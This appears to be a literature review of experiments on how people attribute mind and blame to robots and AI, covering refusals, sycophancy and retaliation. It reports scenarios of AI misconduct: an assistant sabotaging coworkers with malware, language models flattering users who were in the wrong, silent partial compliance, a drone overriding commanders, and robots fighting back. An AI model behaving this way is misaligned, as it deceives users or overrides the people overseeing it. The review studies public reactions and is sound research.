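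In the experiment with the clearest result, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked a man in the back or ran to kneel beside him. They rated the attacker lower than the helper on agency, experience and consciousness, whether it was a human or a robot. The experiment had no neutral version, so people may have attributed less mind to the attacker, more to the helper, or both. All three explanations contradict the prediction that wrongdoing and good deeds make someone seem equally agentic.

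The participants judged the robot's behaviour about as severely as the human's, even though they thought the robot had far less capacity to feel. They thought the man suffered slightly less when he was with a robot (5.68 out of 7, compared with 6.09 with a human). The kick was unprovoked, so the similar judgments may not hold for a kick in self-defence, where the kicker's own capacity for pain may matter more.

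In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, and a hand either pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower. Participants attributed more mind to burned faces than to unburned ones. For the robot facing the taser, the average rating rose from 2.00 without a burn to 2.28 with one, on a scale up to 7, still far below the 4.19 for an uninjured human. Participants also judged threatening the robot to be much less wrong than threatening the human.

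Typecasting can explain why an injured robot seems more able to feel, since the injury marks it as a patient. It is also consistent with the finding that the taser and the flower did not differ in their effect on overall perceived mind, because being helped and being harmed both make someone a patient. But people may infer from a burn that something hurts without assigning any moral role. Dehumanisation better fits a separate measure, on which participants were less inclined to regard the face as a mere object when someone offered it a flower.

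Küster and Swiderska did not ask participants how much agency the burned faces had, so they could not test typecasting's more distinctive claim that victims seem less able to plan and act. If true, that claim would mean people blame a mistreated robot less for hitting back. Across the two papers, dehumanisation explains how people see robots that do harm better than typecasting does, but it is still unclear whether typecasting explains anything about how people see robots that are harmed.

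### Conflicting findings on blame

Several experiments help to explain why some studies find that people blame machines more than humans and others find the reverse.

Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested whether people blame a machine more when it is described as an autonomous robot. In their first study, 145 people read short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impales a car plant worker in the shoulder. Some accounts attributed the accident to a "fabrication machine" and others to an "autonomous fabrication robot", but they were otherwise identical. Participants blamed the robots slightly more, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They also attributed more agency to the robots, which statistically accounted for roughly half of the difference in blame.

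A second study with 143 people had similar results and also measured experience, which the label did not change. In a third, about a military robot involved in a civilian's death, participants assigned more agency and blame to the robot when it was more sophisticated. This strengthens the case that perceived agency causes blame, because the researchers varied the robot's abilities rather than only its name. But none of the studies included a human who did the same thing, so they can't show a double standard.

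*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment with 513 participants about a polluting fertilizer. Jarvis, who chose the fertilizer for a farming company's potato fields, was an employee, a subcontracted company or a robot able to make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people fell seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was rainy.

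Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot took it, and whether Jarvis knew affected their judgments most. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people normally blame someone at least as much when things turn out badly as when they turn out well.

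They suggest that a disaster makes people want someone who can properly answer for it. Blaming a robot would not meet that need, so people blame it less and look for a responsible human. When nobody gets hurt, there is less to answer for, and people can blame the robot freely. This explanation is reasonable but untested, since the experiment did not measure how much blame people thought the robot's designers or owners deserved. The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak. The drop in the robot's blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the risk (p = 0.047) and was not significant when it did not know (p = 0.078).

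Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Hong on self-driving cars that found the opposite. Participants blamed an automated driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and the gap widened as the harm grew. One possible reason is that people reading the fertilizer story could easily blame the farming company instead, whereas a story about a car with no human driver may offer no obvious alternative. Another is that people may forgive a human driver because they can imagine making the same mistake.

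A third approach asks how people arrive at their judgments. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, asked 625 people in the UK to judge nine actions by "Alice", such as plagiarizing song lyrics or injuring a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a falling tree. Alice was a human or one of four machines, which the descriptions presented as high or low in agency and in experience. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each action was, and the researchers modelled wrongness as a function of the other two ratings, on scales from 0 to 1:

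- Human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention
- High-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.215 × harm + 0.222 × intention + 0.310 × harm × intention
- Low-agency machine: wrongness = 0.198 + 0.380 × harm + 0.222 × intention

For an accident that causes the maximum harm, the formulas give 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a high-agency machine and 0.58 for a low-agency one. If the same harm is fully intentional, they give 0.96, 0.95 and 0.80, in the same order. People therefore seem to judge low-agency machines more harshly than humans for accidents and more leniently for deliberate harm. As a machine's perceived agency rises, judgments of it move closer to judgments of a human. Perceived experience had no consistent effect.

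This could explain why people judge automated drivers harshly in studies of accidents, but it doesn't explain the fertilizer results, where the robot received less blame than the human even when it did not know about the pollution. Zhang and colleagues measured wrongness rather than blame, and the fertilizer experiment shows that the two can differ. Most of the actions they used also seemed fairly unintentional, so the figures for deliberate harm depend heavily on the model. If the pattern holds, people would judge a chatbot that seems to have refused or retaliated on purpose much as they would judge a human, but would judge one that seems to have malfunctioned mainly by the damage.

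Blame may also depend on whether the machine acts or fails to act. In several of the dilemma experiments that Stuart and Kneer review, participants blamed humans more than machines for acting, but blamed machines more than humans for failing to act, which typically meant not diverting a runaway train. A refusal is also a failure to act, so people might judge a machine's refusal less leniently than they usually judge omissions. The comparison is loose, however, because most refusals don't result in anyone's death.

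### Blame for developers and operators

When a machine does something wrong, people can also blame whoever built it, deployed it, supervised it or gave it instructions. A common worry is that blaming the machine lets these people escape blame. Dawtry and Callan tested a version of this by asking how much blame a human manager deserved for the accidents. Participants blamed the manager almost exactly as much when the accident involved an "autonomous robot" as when it involved a "machine". The military study gave the same result for the humans responsible for operating the robot safely, so the additional blame participants gave the robot did not reduce the blame they gave the people in charge.

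This may hold only where a human has a clear duty. The researchers told participants that the manager was directly responsible for employees' health and safety, which made the manager hard to excuse. Without that information, people may shift blame to the AI more easily. Stuart and Kneer cite earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers.

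Studies of self-driving cars suggest that people can also shift blame towards the developer. Dawtry and Callan describe a study in which people blamed an automated car for an accident more than an ordinary car, but less than the ordinary car's driver. Blame increased most for the manufacturer and the government. In research on service robots, people similarly blamed the robot less than the firm that deployed it. Making a machine more autonomous takes a human away from the controls and makes the decisions of those who designed and approved it more important.

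A developer's share of the blame might be even larger for protective behaviour, because a chatbot's refusal may be exactly what its developer trained it to do, whereas a manufacturer tries to prevent factory accidents. A user who objects to the refusal could reasonably hold the company responsible for the policy and the model only for applying it badly. If the company's staff reviewed the conversation and contacted the police, there may be little to blame the model for. None of these experiments asked participants to divide blame in such a case.

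### Moral spillover

Blame for one AI system's act can also spread to other AI systems that had nothing to do with it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested this moral spillover in two experiments with American participants. Both used a story about an office assistant whose department has an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts its coworkers' work, and many employees get scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download specialized software, and work continues as usual.

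Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against an authority's instructions, and moral things, such as rescuing someone at risk to itself. They also rated how much moral concern it deserved, and answered the same questions about the group it belonged to. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

The first experiment, with 720 people, compared a chatbot assistant with a human one and measured how people rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. The assistant's sabotage raised the immorality rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. Across both groups, the sabotage accounted for 13 percent of the variation in immorality ratings, after setting aside the other factors. It also lowered moral ratings and moral concern, accounting for 6 percent and 2 percent of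 their variation. The spillover from one assistant to its group was not reliably larger for chatbots than for humans, so this experiment found no double standard.

The second experiment, with 684 people, made three changes. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and the story called it either "a human assistant" or "a smart artificial assistant". The groups became AIs in general and humans in general, and every participant rated both. This time the results diverged:

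| Rating | After neutral act | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality of the AI assistant | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Immorality of the human assistant | 2.70 | 5.58 |
| Immorality of AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Immorality of humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Moral concern for AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Moral concern for humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Sabotage by one AI made people see AIs in general as more immoral and less deserving of concern, but sabotage by one human did not reliably change views of humanity. This difference accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in immorality ratings, a modest effect.

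Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it concerns how far people generalize, not how harshly they judge. Participants rated the AI saboteur as less immoral than the human one. They also rated the AI as slightly less immoral when neither had done anything wrong, and sabotage raised both immorality ratings by similar amounts. After reading about the AI's sabotage, participants still thought AIs in general were less immoral than humans in general. However, the AI's sabotage lowered their opinion of AIs more than the human's sabotage lowered their opinion of humans.

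The paper reports the individual ratings in the first experiment inconsistently. According to its text, the chatbot's immorality rating rose more than the human's, but the printed averages rose from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. If the averages are right, participants judged the human saboteur more harshly in both experiments.

The researchers suggest that people see AIs as much alike but see humanity, which they know well and belong to, as varied. That would explain why one human's behaviour affected views of human personal assistants, a narrow group, but not of humans in general. They did not test this directly, and because they changed three things at once, the experiments can't show which change stopped the spillover to humans in general. The comparison between humans and AIs is also difficult because people have met thousands of humans, so one more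 story should hardly change their opinion, whereas someone who knows little about AI might reasonably learn something from a single case. Spillover between AIs need not reflect a fear of machine rebellion, since it also occurred between human assistants.

Independent research outside the moral domain also supports the asymmetry. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, about errors in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure reduced people's confidence in other AIs more than a human official's failure reduced their confidence in other humans.

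These findings apply to protective behaviour only by inference, because the assistant committed sabotage that was selfish and dishonest and hurt coworkers who had not provoked it. A chatbot that refuses to help a stalker differs in all these ways, and people who approve of the refusal would have no bad opinion to extend to other systems. The experiments also didn't include good deeds, so they can't show whether approval would spread in the same way. The risk is greater for behaviour that many people consider wrong, such as retaliating against a rude user or reporting an innocent one to the police. Other developers could then lose some public trust even if their own systems would never do this.

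## Experiments on refusing requests and resisting pressure

Machines can refuse for different reasons, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples involving robots. One robot doesn't bring its owner a sandwich because it can't find the ingredients. A robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn, even with nobody watching. Another robot won't fetch a beer for its alcoholic owner. The owner who wanted a sandwich has no reason to feel judged, but the taxi passenger and the owner who wanted a beer might.

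Chatbots refuse some requests because they lack information and others because the request seems harmful. A refusal for lack of information mainly raises doubts about the system's competence. A moral refusal also implies that the user may have asked for something wrong and that a machine is entitled to judge that. Findings about one kind of refusal may therefore not hold for the other.

According to Nahar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. The study did not vary the user's goal, so it could not show whether people judge a refusal differently when the user has bad intentions.

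### Refusals on moral grounds

Zheng and colleagues varied the wording and the user's motive. Participants used four chatbots, each covering one safety concern: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information or privacy. They made two requests to each chatbot, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful one. The requests sounded innocent by themselves. For example, a participant might ask how to make fire without matches, either as a camper learning survival skills or as someone planning to destroy evidence of a crime.

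Zheng and colleagues prepared five styles of reply. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection declined but offered related, safer information. Partial compliance, which they counted as a refusal, gave general information without usable details and without mentioning that anything was left out. Full compliance answered the request. For some participants, the chatbots refused only the harmful requests, and for the others, only the harmless ones.

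The style of the chatbot's reply accounted for 21.9 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's motive accounted for only 0.04 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus more on how a chatbot refuses than on detecting bad intentions.

However, the figure for motive is misleading, because a harmful motive could make refusal seem more appropriate and compliance less appropriate, and the two effects would largely cancel out. The averages below are given separately for refusal and compliance. They were calculated by adding up the study's published regression coefficients, assuming groups of equal size. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

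| Reply | Appropriateness, harmless motive | Appropriateness, harmful motive | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Participants therefore took the motive into account, rating a direct refusal about a point more appropriate when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people in harmful roles reacted worse to refusals. They rely on individual coefficients from a regression that included the motive, the style of reply and whether the reply suited the motive. But the motive and the style together determine whether the reply suits the motive, so the regression can't separate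 the three effects, and only the combined averages are meaningful.

Participants disliked a chatbot's blunt refusal of a harmful request but, on average, did not think it improper. They rated a blunt refusal of a harmless request 3.1 for appropriateness, below the midpoint of 4. This was the closest they came to condemnation, but it is weak evidence of it because nobody asked them whether the chatbot had done something wrong or deserved blame.

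Participants' feelings fit this reading. Average frustration rose from 2.3 with full compliance to about 5.2 with a direct refusal, while disturbance, which the survey described as feeling bothered, hurt or distressed, rose only from 1.9 to about 3.5. Participants' ratings of how far the chatbot had complied also helped to predict their satisfaction, but had almost no bearing on how appropriate they found its response once the researchers accounted for their expectations. Chatbot ratings that record only users' preferences, such as votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, can't distinguish these reactions.

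Partial compliance was the most popular way of withholding information, possibly because people didn't notice that anything was being withheld. Participants rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points less for a direct refusal. People might think a chatbot dishonest if they later discovered it had been deliberately vague, but the study did not test this. The nine language models in the study rarely replied this way to harmful requests. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance below the other refusals.

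Participants also only pretended to have harmful motives. Someone pretending to plan a crime loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, and may answer as a decent person should rather than as a criminal would. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in role. The requests were also worded innocently, which probably made refusals look worse. For example, a chatbot's refusal to describe the benefits of a balanced diet would seem odd even if the participant wanted the answer for a misleading advertisement. People might approve more of refusals when the request itself is plainly dangerous.

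### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Nahar and colleagues tested refusals that were unrelated to ethics. Each participant saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's replies. One group saw no refusals, and the other four saw either two or four refusals, with or without an explanation. The explanations were that the system had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

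Explanations made refusals more satisfying only when refusals were rare. Among participants who saw two refusals, an explanation raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, small enough to be due to chance. Seeing more refusals did not make unexplained ones less satisfying, perhaps because their scores were already close to the minimum.

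Participants strongly preferred false answers to refusals. They were about 1.9 points more satisfied with an answer, true or false, than with a refusal, but only about 0.75 points more satisfied with a true answer than with a false one. Even when refusals were rare and explained, participants' average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower (3.21) than that of participants who saw no refusals but more false answers (3.38).

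The researchers also asked participants questions about how much they disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it more gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. But they did not show a stronger preference for answers over refusals when they rated individual replies, so they may have disliked the system as a whole.

None of these ratings measured whether participants thought the system was right to refuse. A participant could be annoyed at getting no answer and still think that admitting ignorance was better than making something up. Repeated refusals might also have a different effect when they are made on moral grounds. The chatbot has a reason to refuse each of four harmful requests, but a user who is refused four innocent ones may feel repeatedly accused.

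### How wording can imply an accusation

A chatbot's refusal can sound apologetic and still imply an accusation. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to open with regret but then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the reason given for a refusal can shift responsibility. It draws on the idea of face, the self-image that people try to protect in conversation. Any refusal threatens the face of the person who asked, but some reasons threaten it more than others. A speaker who claims to be unable to comply takes responsibility for the refusal. Citing a rule shifts responsibility to whoever made the rule, and saying the request is wrong shifts it to the person who asked.

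In Zheng and colleagues' study, a user asks a chatbot how to recover deleted messages from a phone. In one version, the user is helping a relative recover family photos and messages. In the other, the user wants to expose someone else's private conversations. The following examples of how the chatbot could refuse are invented.

| Reason for refusing | Possible reply | What it implies about the user |
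|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I don't know how to recover messages from that phone." | Nothing bad. The request was reasonable, but the system could not meet it. |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with message recovery." | The request falls under a rule, though the user may be innocent. |
| Ethics | "Reading someone else's private messages is wrong, so I won't help." | The user is trying to spy on someone. |

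The ethical reply would describe the snooper fairly but falsely accuse the helpful relative. The policy reply avoids the accusation and makes clear that a company set the limit, so a user who objects knows whom to blame. It may still sound evasive because it gives no reason for the rule.

Current models usually give moral reasons for refusing harmful requests. Li and colleagues sent 200 such requests to 16 models, which refused 77 percent of the time. The models gave an ethical reason in 70 percent of these refusals, gave no reason in 23 percent, cited policy in 6 percent and said they were unable to comply in 1 percent. Apologies have become much rarer. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in no more than 4 percent.

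Even expressions of concern can imply that something is wrong with the user. One model refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. About 40 percent of refusals of requests about suicide or self-harm described the request or its intention as wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could add to the shame of people already in distress. They did not test how users react, and because all their requests were harmful, the results don't show how often models accuse innocent people.

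In Zheng and colleagues' study, even participants with harmless motives thought explained refusals more appropriate than unexplained ones. Explained refusals were also less disturbing on average. If participants noticed an implied accusation, they seem to have minded it less than getting no reason. But the study did not compare ethical explanations with claims of inability or appeals to policy, so a less accusing explanation might have done even better.

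### Robots that refuse immoral orders

Researchers have asked whether robots should refuse worse requests more harshly. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether the absent student's wallet contains money. The robot then either asks whether the student should really be requesting this or says outright that the request is wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

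Participants could find a response too harsh, too polite or too direct when its tone did not suit the request. The request alone best explained how serious they thought the student's misconduct was and whether they thought it permissible for the robot to comply. The robot's wording did not noticeably change either judgment, but it did affect how much they liked the robot.

The evidence that people like a robot more when its tone matches the request is weaker. The researchers compared statistical models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model explains the data than another. A model in which only the wording affected likeability explained the data about 9 times better than a model with no effects. The figure was about 10 for a model that added a separate effect of the request, and about 7 for one that also let the effect of the wording depend on the request. People may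 have preferred one of the two wordings, whatever the student had asked for.

In a later experiment, participants made the improper requests themselves. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) asked 31 people from a university community to play Riley, who is working with a robot and a teammate called Sam. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to hand over Sam's payment code, falsify the team's time, agree that Sam is unqualified or play a harmless prank. The robot responds to each request in four ways, ranging from a blunt statement that the request is unacceptable to a vague expression of surprise.

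Participants thought the robot's direct, formal responses were more effective and appropriate than its indirect, informal ones. One of the formal responses began with an apology and appealed to the robot's duty, so direct responses weren't necessarily harsh. An informal response called Riley "friend" and made a sarcastic remark. Mott and colleagues had suggested that false familiarity from a robot might seem disingenuous. The sample was small and young (average age 23.5), so the preference for formality may not hold more widely.

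In both experiments the robot always declined or expressed disapproval, so the results show how people want a robot to object but not whether they want it to object at all. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a scenario in which the robot can also comply. A supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated limit, and the robot either lifts it, refuses on safety grounds, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rate how appropriate each response is and how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong. This design can test whether refusing reduces the blame a robot receives, as well as which refusal people find most appropriate.

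### Cancelling a military strike

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, compared human and machine refusal. The 720 participants read about a planned missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but it could kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

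| Decision | Judged wrong when made by the human pilot | Judged wrong when made by the drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launch the strike | 15% | 28% |

The blame ratings followed a similar pattern. Participants blamed the pilot slightly more than the machines for cancelling the strike (by 0.28 standard deviations) and slightly less for launching it (by 0.16). A second experiment with 549 people, which compared only the pilot and the AI, had the same result.

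People did not seem to have different standards for what humans and machines should do. In the later experiments, participants said what the decision-maker should do before learning what it had done. About 83 percent said the human should launch the strike, 83 percent said the AI should, and 80 percent said the drone should.

Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame comes from the pilot's place in the chain of command. People may think the pilot has a duty to carry out an approved strike, which partly excuses him for launching it and makes cancelling it harder to justify. They may see a machine as more independent. In a third experiment, participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, on a 100-point scale. The gap fell to 8.5 points when the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. This supports the explanation, but the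 change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

People blamed a machine that went against its commanders less than a human who did the same. This suggests that they don't simply expect machines to serve, since that expectation should have made them especially harsh on the machine. The result also differs from the runaway-train experiments, in which people typically blamed machines more than humans for failing to act. Those experiments don't usually involve a chain of command, which may matter more than whether the machine or human acts.

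The researchers excluded participants who did not accept that a machine could be a moral decision-maker. In the first experiment, this removed 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. Many of them had objected that the AI or drone was only a machine or was following its programming, so the exclusions probably removed the people most likely to think that machines should obey. The exclusions also made the comparison with the human pilot less fair, because nobody who read about the pilot could be excluded for the same reason.

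The strike also differs from most chatbot refusals. Most participants wanted the missile launched, so a machine that cancelled the strike went against their judgment as well as the commanders'. Most people would probably agree with a chatbot that refused to help a stalker. Cancelling the strike also protects a child, so participants may partly have been judging the machine's defence of someone else rather than its refusal.

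### Holding to a judgment under pressure

None of these experiments tested how people judge a machine that resists manipulation. The chatbots replied once to each request, and the robots responded once. Nobody flattered or threatened them or invented an emergency to make them give in, and nobody tried to overrule the drone after it cancelled the strike.

The closest evidence concerns AI systems that tell users they are in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

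The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical AI model over eight rounds of live chat. The third experiment comes closest to testing resistance, because participants could keep arguing their side. But the researchers did not ask them to put pressure on the model, and some may have readily accepted the criticism.

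Participants rated sycophantic replies, which took their side, 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. In the first and third experiments they also reported 6 to 9 percent more moral trust in it, meaning belief in its integrity. Users may therefore find an AI system that keeps disagreeing with them less pleasant and slightly less principled. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair" even when the models merely echoed their views.

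A loss of moral trust is closer to condemnation than dissatisfaction is, but someone can doubt an adviser's integrity a little without thinking the adviser was wrong to disagree. Tone may also matter. In the first experiment, the gap in moral trust between supportive and critical replies was smaller when they were warm and human-like, although tone did not reliably affect the other ratings.

In the second experiment, all 801 participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that another person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the writer more and were more willing to return for further advice. Believing that a human had written the reply raised moral trust by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.7 points for a sycophantic reply. However, the reported results don't suggest that participants penalized AI more than a human for disagreeing.

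The critical replies also made participants more likely to apologize or admit fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75 percent did so, compared with 50 percent of those who had read sycophantic ones. The person receiving the apology might think better of the critical AI than the user did, but the experiments collected ratings only from users.

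## Experiments on machines that protest or fight back

People can excuse a machine's retaliation most easily if they think someone wronged the machine first. In experiments, many people condemn cruelty to robots, but often because of what it reveals about the attacker rather than any harm to the robot.

### Judgments of people who mistreat robots

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 participants one of three short videos. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. On average, participants reported less anger about the spider-like robot (3.04) than about the two-legged robot (4.19) or the humanoid (4.12).

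The spider lost its legs, so viewers' anger did not depend only on the amount of damage. But the videos differed in more than the robot's shape. Some viewers thought the leg-breaking was a test of how the machine would cope. In the other two videos, people laughed as they kicked the robots, which looks less like a test.

In their written comments, participants who saw the spider wrote mainly about property and whether the robot could feel anything, while those who saw the other robots more often criticised the attackers. One of the latter thought that a person who treats a robot badly would probably treat people badly too. Some objected in particular to bullying something that "cannot fight back". A robot that does fight back would lose some of that sympathy because it would no longer seem helpless.

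Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, seem to describe the same participants, since the sample size, average age and anger ratings all match. They divided participants into two groups by how much weight they gave to care and fairness compared with loyalty, authority and purity. The robot's form affected anger in much the same way in both groups. Among people who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, about 40 percent of those who saw a two-legged or humanoid robot supported some legal protection for robots.

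In response to the legal question, one participant who had watched the humanoid wrote that it "should be able to defend itself from such abuse". The researchers didn't ask about self-defence, so this remark doesn't show how common the view is.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to robots is a vice but kindness to them is not a virtue, because a virtuous act needs a recipient that can feel. If most people share this intuition, they should condemn cruelty to robots more than they praise kindness. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* with 146 people and 40 short texts about someone's treatment of a robot, covering ten levels of moral permissibility. Each participant read four texts from one level and rated the person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance from 1 to 10.

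The published averages do not support Sparrow's prediction. Averaged across all four virtues, the ratings were 3.1 at the least permissible level and 7.9 at the most permissible. Both are 2.4 points from the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so participants praised the best treatment about as strongly as they condemned the worst. This comparison assumes that the kindest acts in the texts were as good as the cruellest were bad, which is hard to establish.

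Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion less convincingly. They plotted virtue ratings against participants' own permissibility ratings and found that a cubic curve, which they count as symmetrical, fitted best. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, and that point need not represent neutral treatment. Participants' answers to the three permissibility questions were also inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.29, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

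None of this shows that people think a robot can be wronged. Someone can despise a person who kicks a robot, or admire a person who rescues it, and still believe the robot feels nothing. In that case, their contempt for the attacker would do little to justify the robot hitting back.

### The same fight with a human and a robot

In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) compared retaliation by a human and a robot using almost identical footage. The footage came from the company Corridor Digital, which had released a video in 2019 of people tormenting what looks like Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, until it fights back. The company had filmed a human actor and then replaced the actor with a computer-generated robot, and it gave the researchers both versions.

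The researchers cut each version into 16 clips. In 14 of them, people abuse the victim, for example by shouting insults, kicking it in the back or shooting at it. In the other two, the victim fights back, first by grabbing a hockey stick from an attacker and throwing it to the ground, and later by hitting and kicking the attackers.

Each participant watched either the human or the robot version, seeing the abuse clips in random order and then the two clips of fighting back. After each clip, they rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a seven-point scale: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for, required. In Malle's terms, this is a norm judgment rather than a blame judgment. The researchers recruited 166 people online and analysed the answers of 127, of whom 59 had seen the human and 68 the robot.

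| Behaviour | Average acceptability, human victim | Average acceptability, robot victim |
|---|---|---|
| People abusing the victim | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| The victim fighting back | 3.74 | 2.99 |

Participants rated the abuse about equally unacceptable whether the victim was a human or a robot. They rated the human's retaliation close to "discretionary", meaning it was up to the person, but the robot's as "frowned upon". Bartneck and Keijsers had expected no difference in either case.

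Participants rated fighting back as more acceptable than the abuse, by 0.46 points when the victim was a robot and 1.34 points when it was a human. The abuse included a shooting and the retaliation did not, so these figures don't measure how far provocation excuses violence. But both versions had that difference, and the gap in ratings was still almost three times as large for the human.

### How large the gap is

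The gap of 0.75 points is easier to interpret when compared with how much participants' ratings varied. The standard deviation was 1.45 for the human and 1.33 for the robot, or about 1.39 when pooled. The standardised gap is therefore:

(3.74 − 2.99) / 1.39 ≈ 0.54

If the ratings in each group follow a normal distribution, a random person who saw the human has about a 65 percent chance of being more accepting of the retaliation than a random person who saw the robot (Φ(0.54 / √2) ≈ 0.65, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). With no gap, the chance would be 50 percent, so the difference is moderate. Because the sample is small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2 points.

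Bartneck and Keijsers then looked for an explanation in participants' ratings of how abusive each act was. They used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through another variable and a part that does not. Participants rated the robot's retaliation 1.08 points more abusive than the human's. Among people who had seen the same version, each additional point of abusiveness went with a fall of 0.51 points in acceptability. The total effect of −0.74, which differs slightly from the gap above because of rounding, therefore divides as follows:

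- Through perceived abusiveness: 1.08 × (−0.51) ≈ −0.55
- Direct effect: −0.74 − (−0.55) = −0.19

Perceived abusiveness accounts for about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining direct effect could be due to chance (p = 0.39). Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people found the robot's retaliation less acceptable because it seemed more abusive.

But this may restate the verdict rather than explain it. "Abusive" is already a moral term, and people rarely use it for a blow they consider justified. A participant who thought the robot had no right to hit anyone would probably rate the blow both unacceptable and abusive. The analysis cannot show which judgment came first, because participants gave both ratings after watching the same clip. They also rated how violent each act was and whether it was meant to cause harm. Those ratings are closer to plain description and might have explained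 the verdict better, but the published mediation analysis doesn't use them.

### Weaknesses in the design

The researchers excluded people who thought the footage unrealistic or had seen it before, which removed 25 of the 84 who saw the human and 14 of the 82 who saw the robot. More people doubted the footage of the real actor, perhaps because he or she had moved stiffly to imitate a machine. Uneven exclusions can undo some of the benefit of random assignment, and the excluded participants were less inclined than those who remained to attribute feelings and free will to nonhuman things.

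The gap in judgments of retaliation remained statistically significant when the researchers included the participants they had excluded. The finding that people judge abuse of a robot and abuse of a human alike is less secure. In the full sample, abusing the robot seemed slightly more acceptable (2.61 compared with 2.41), although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

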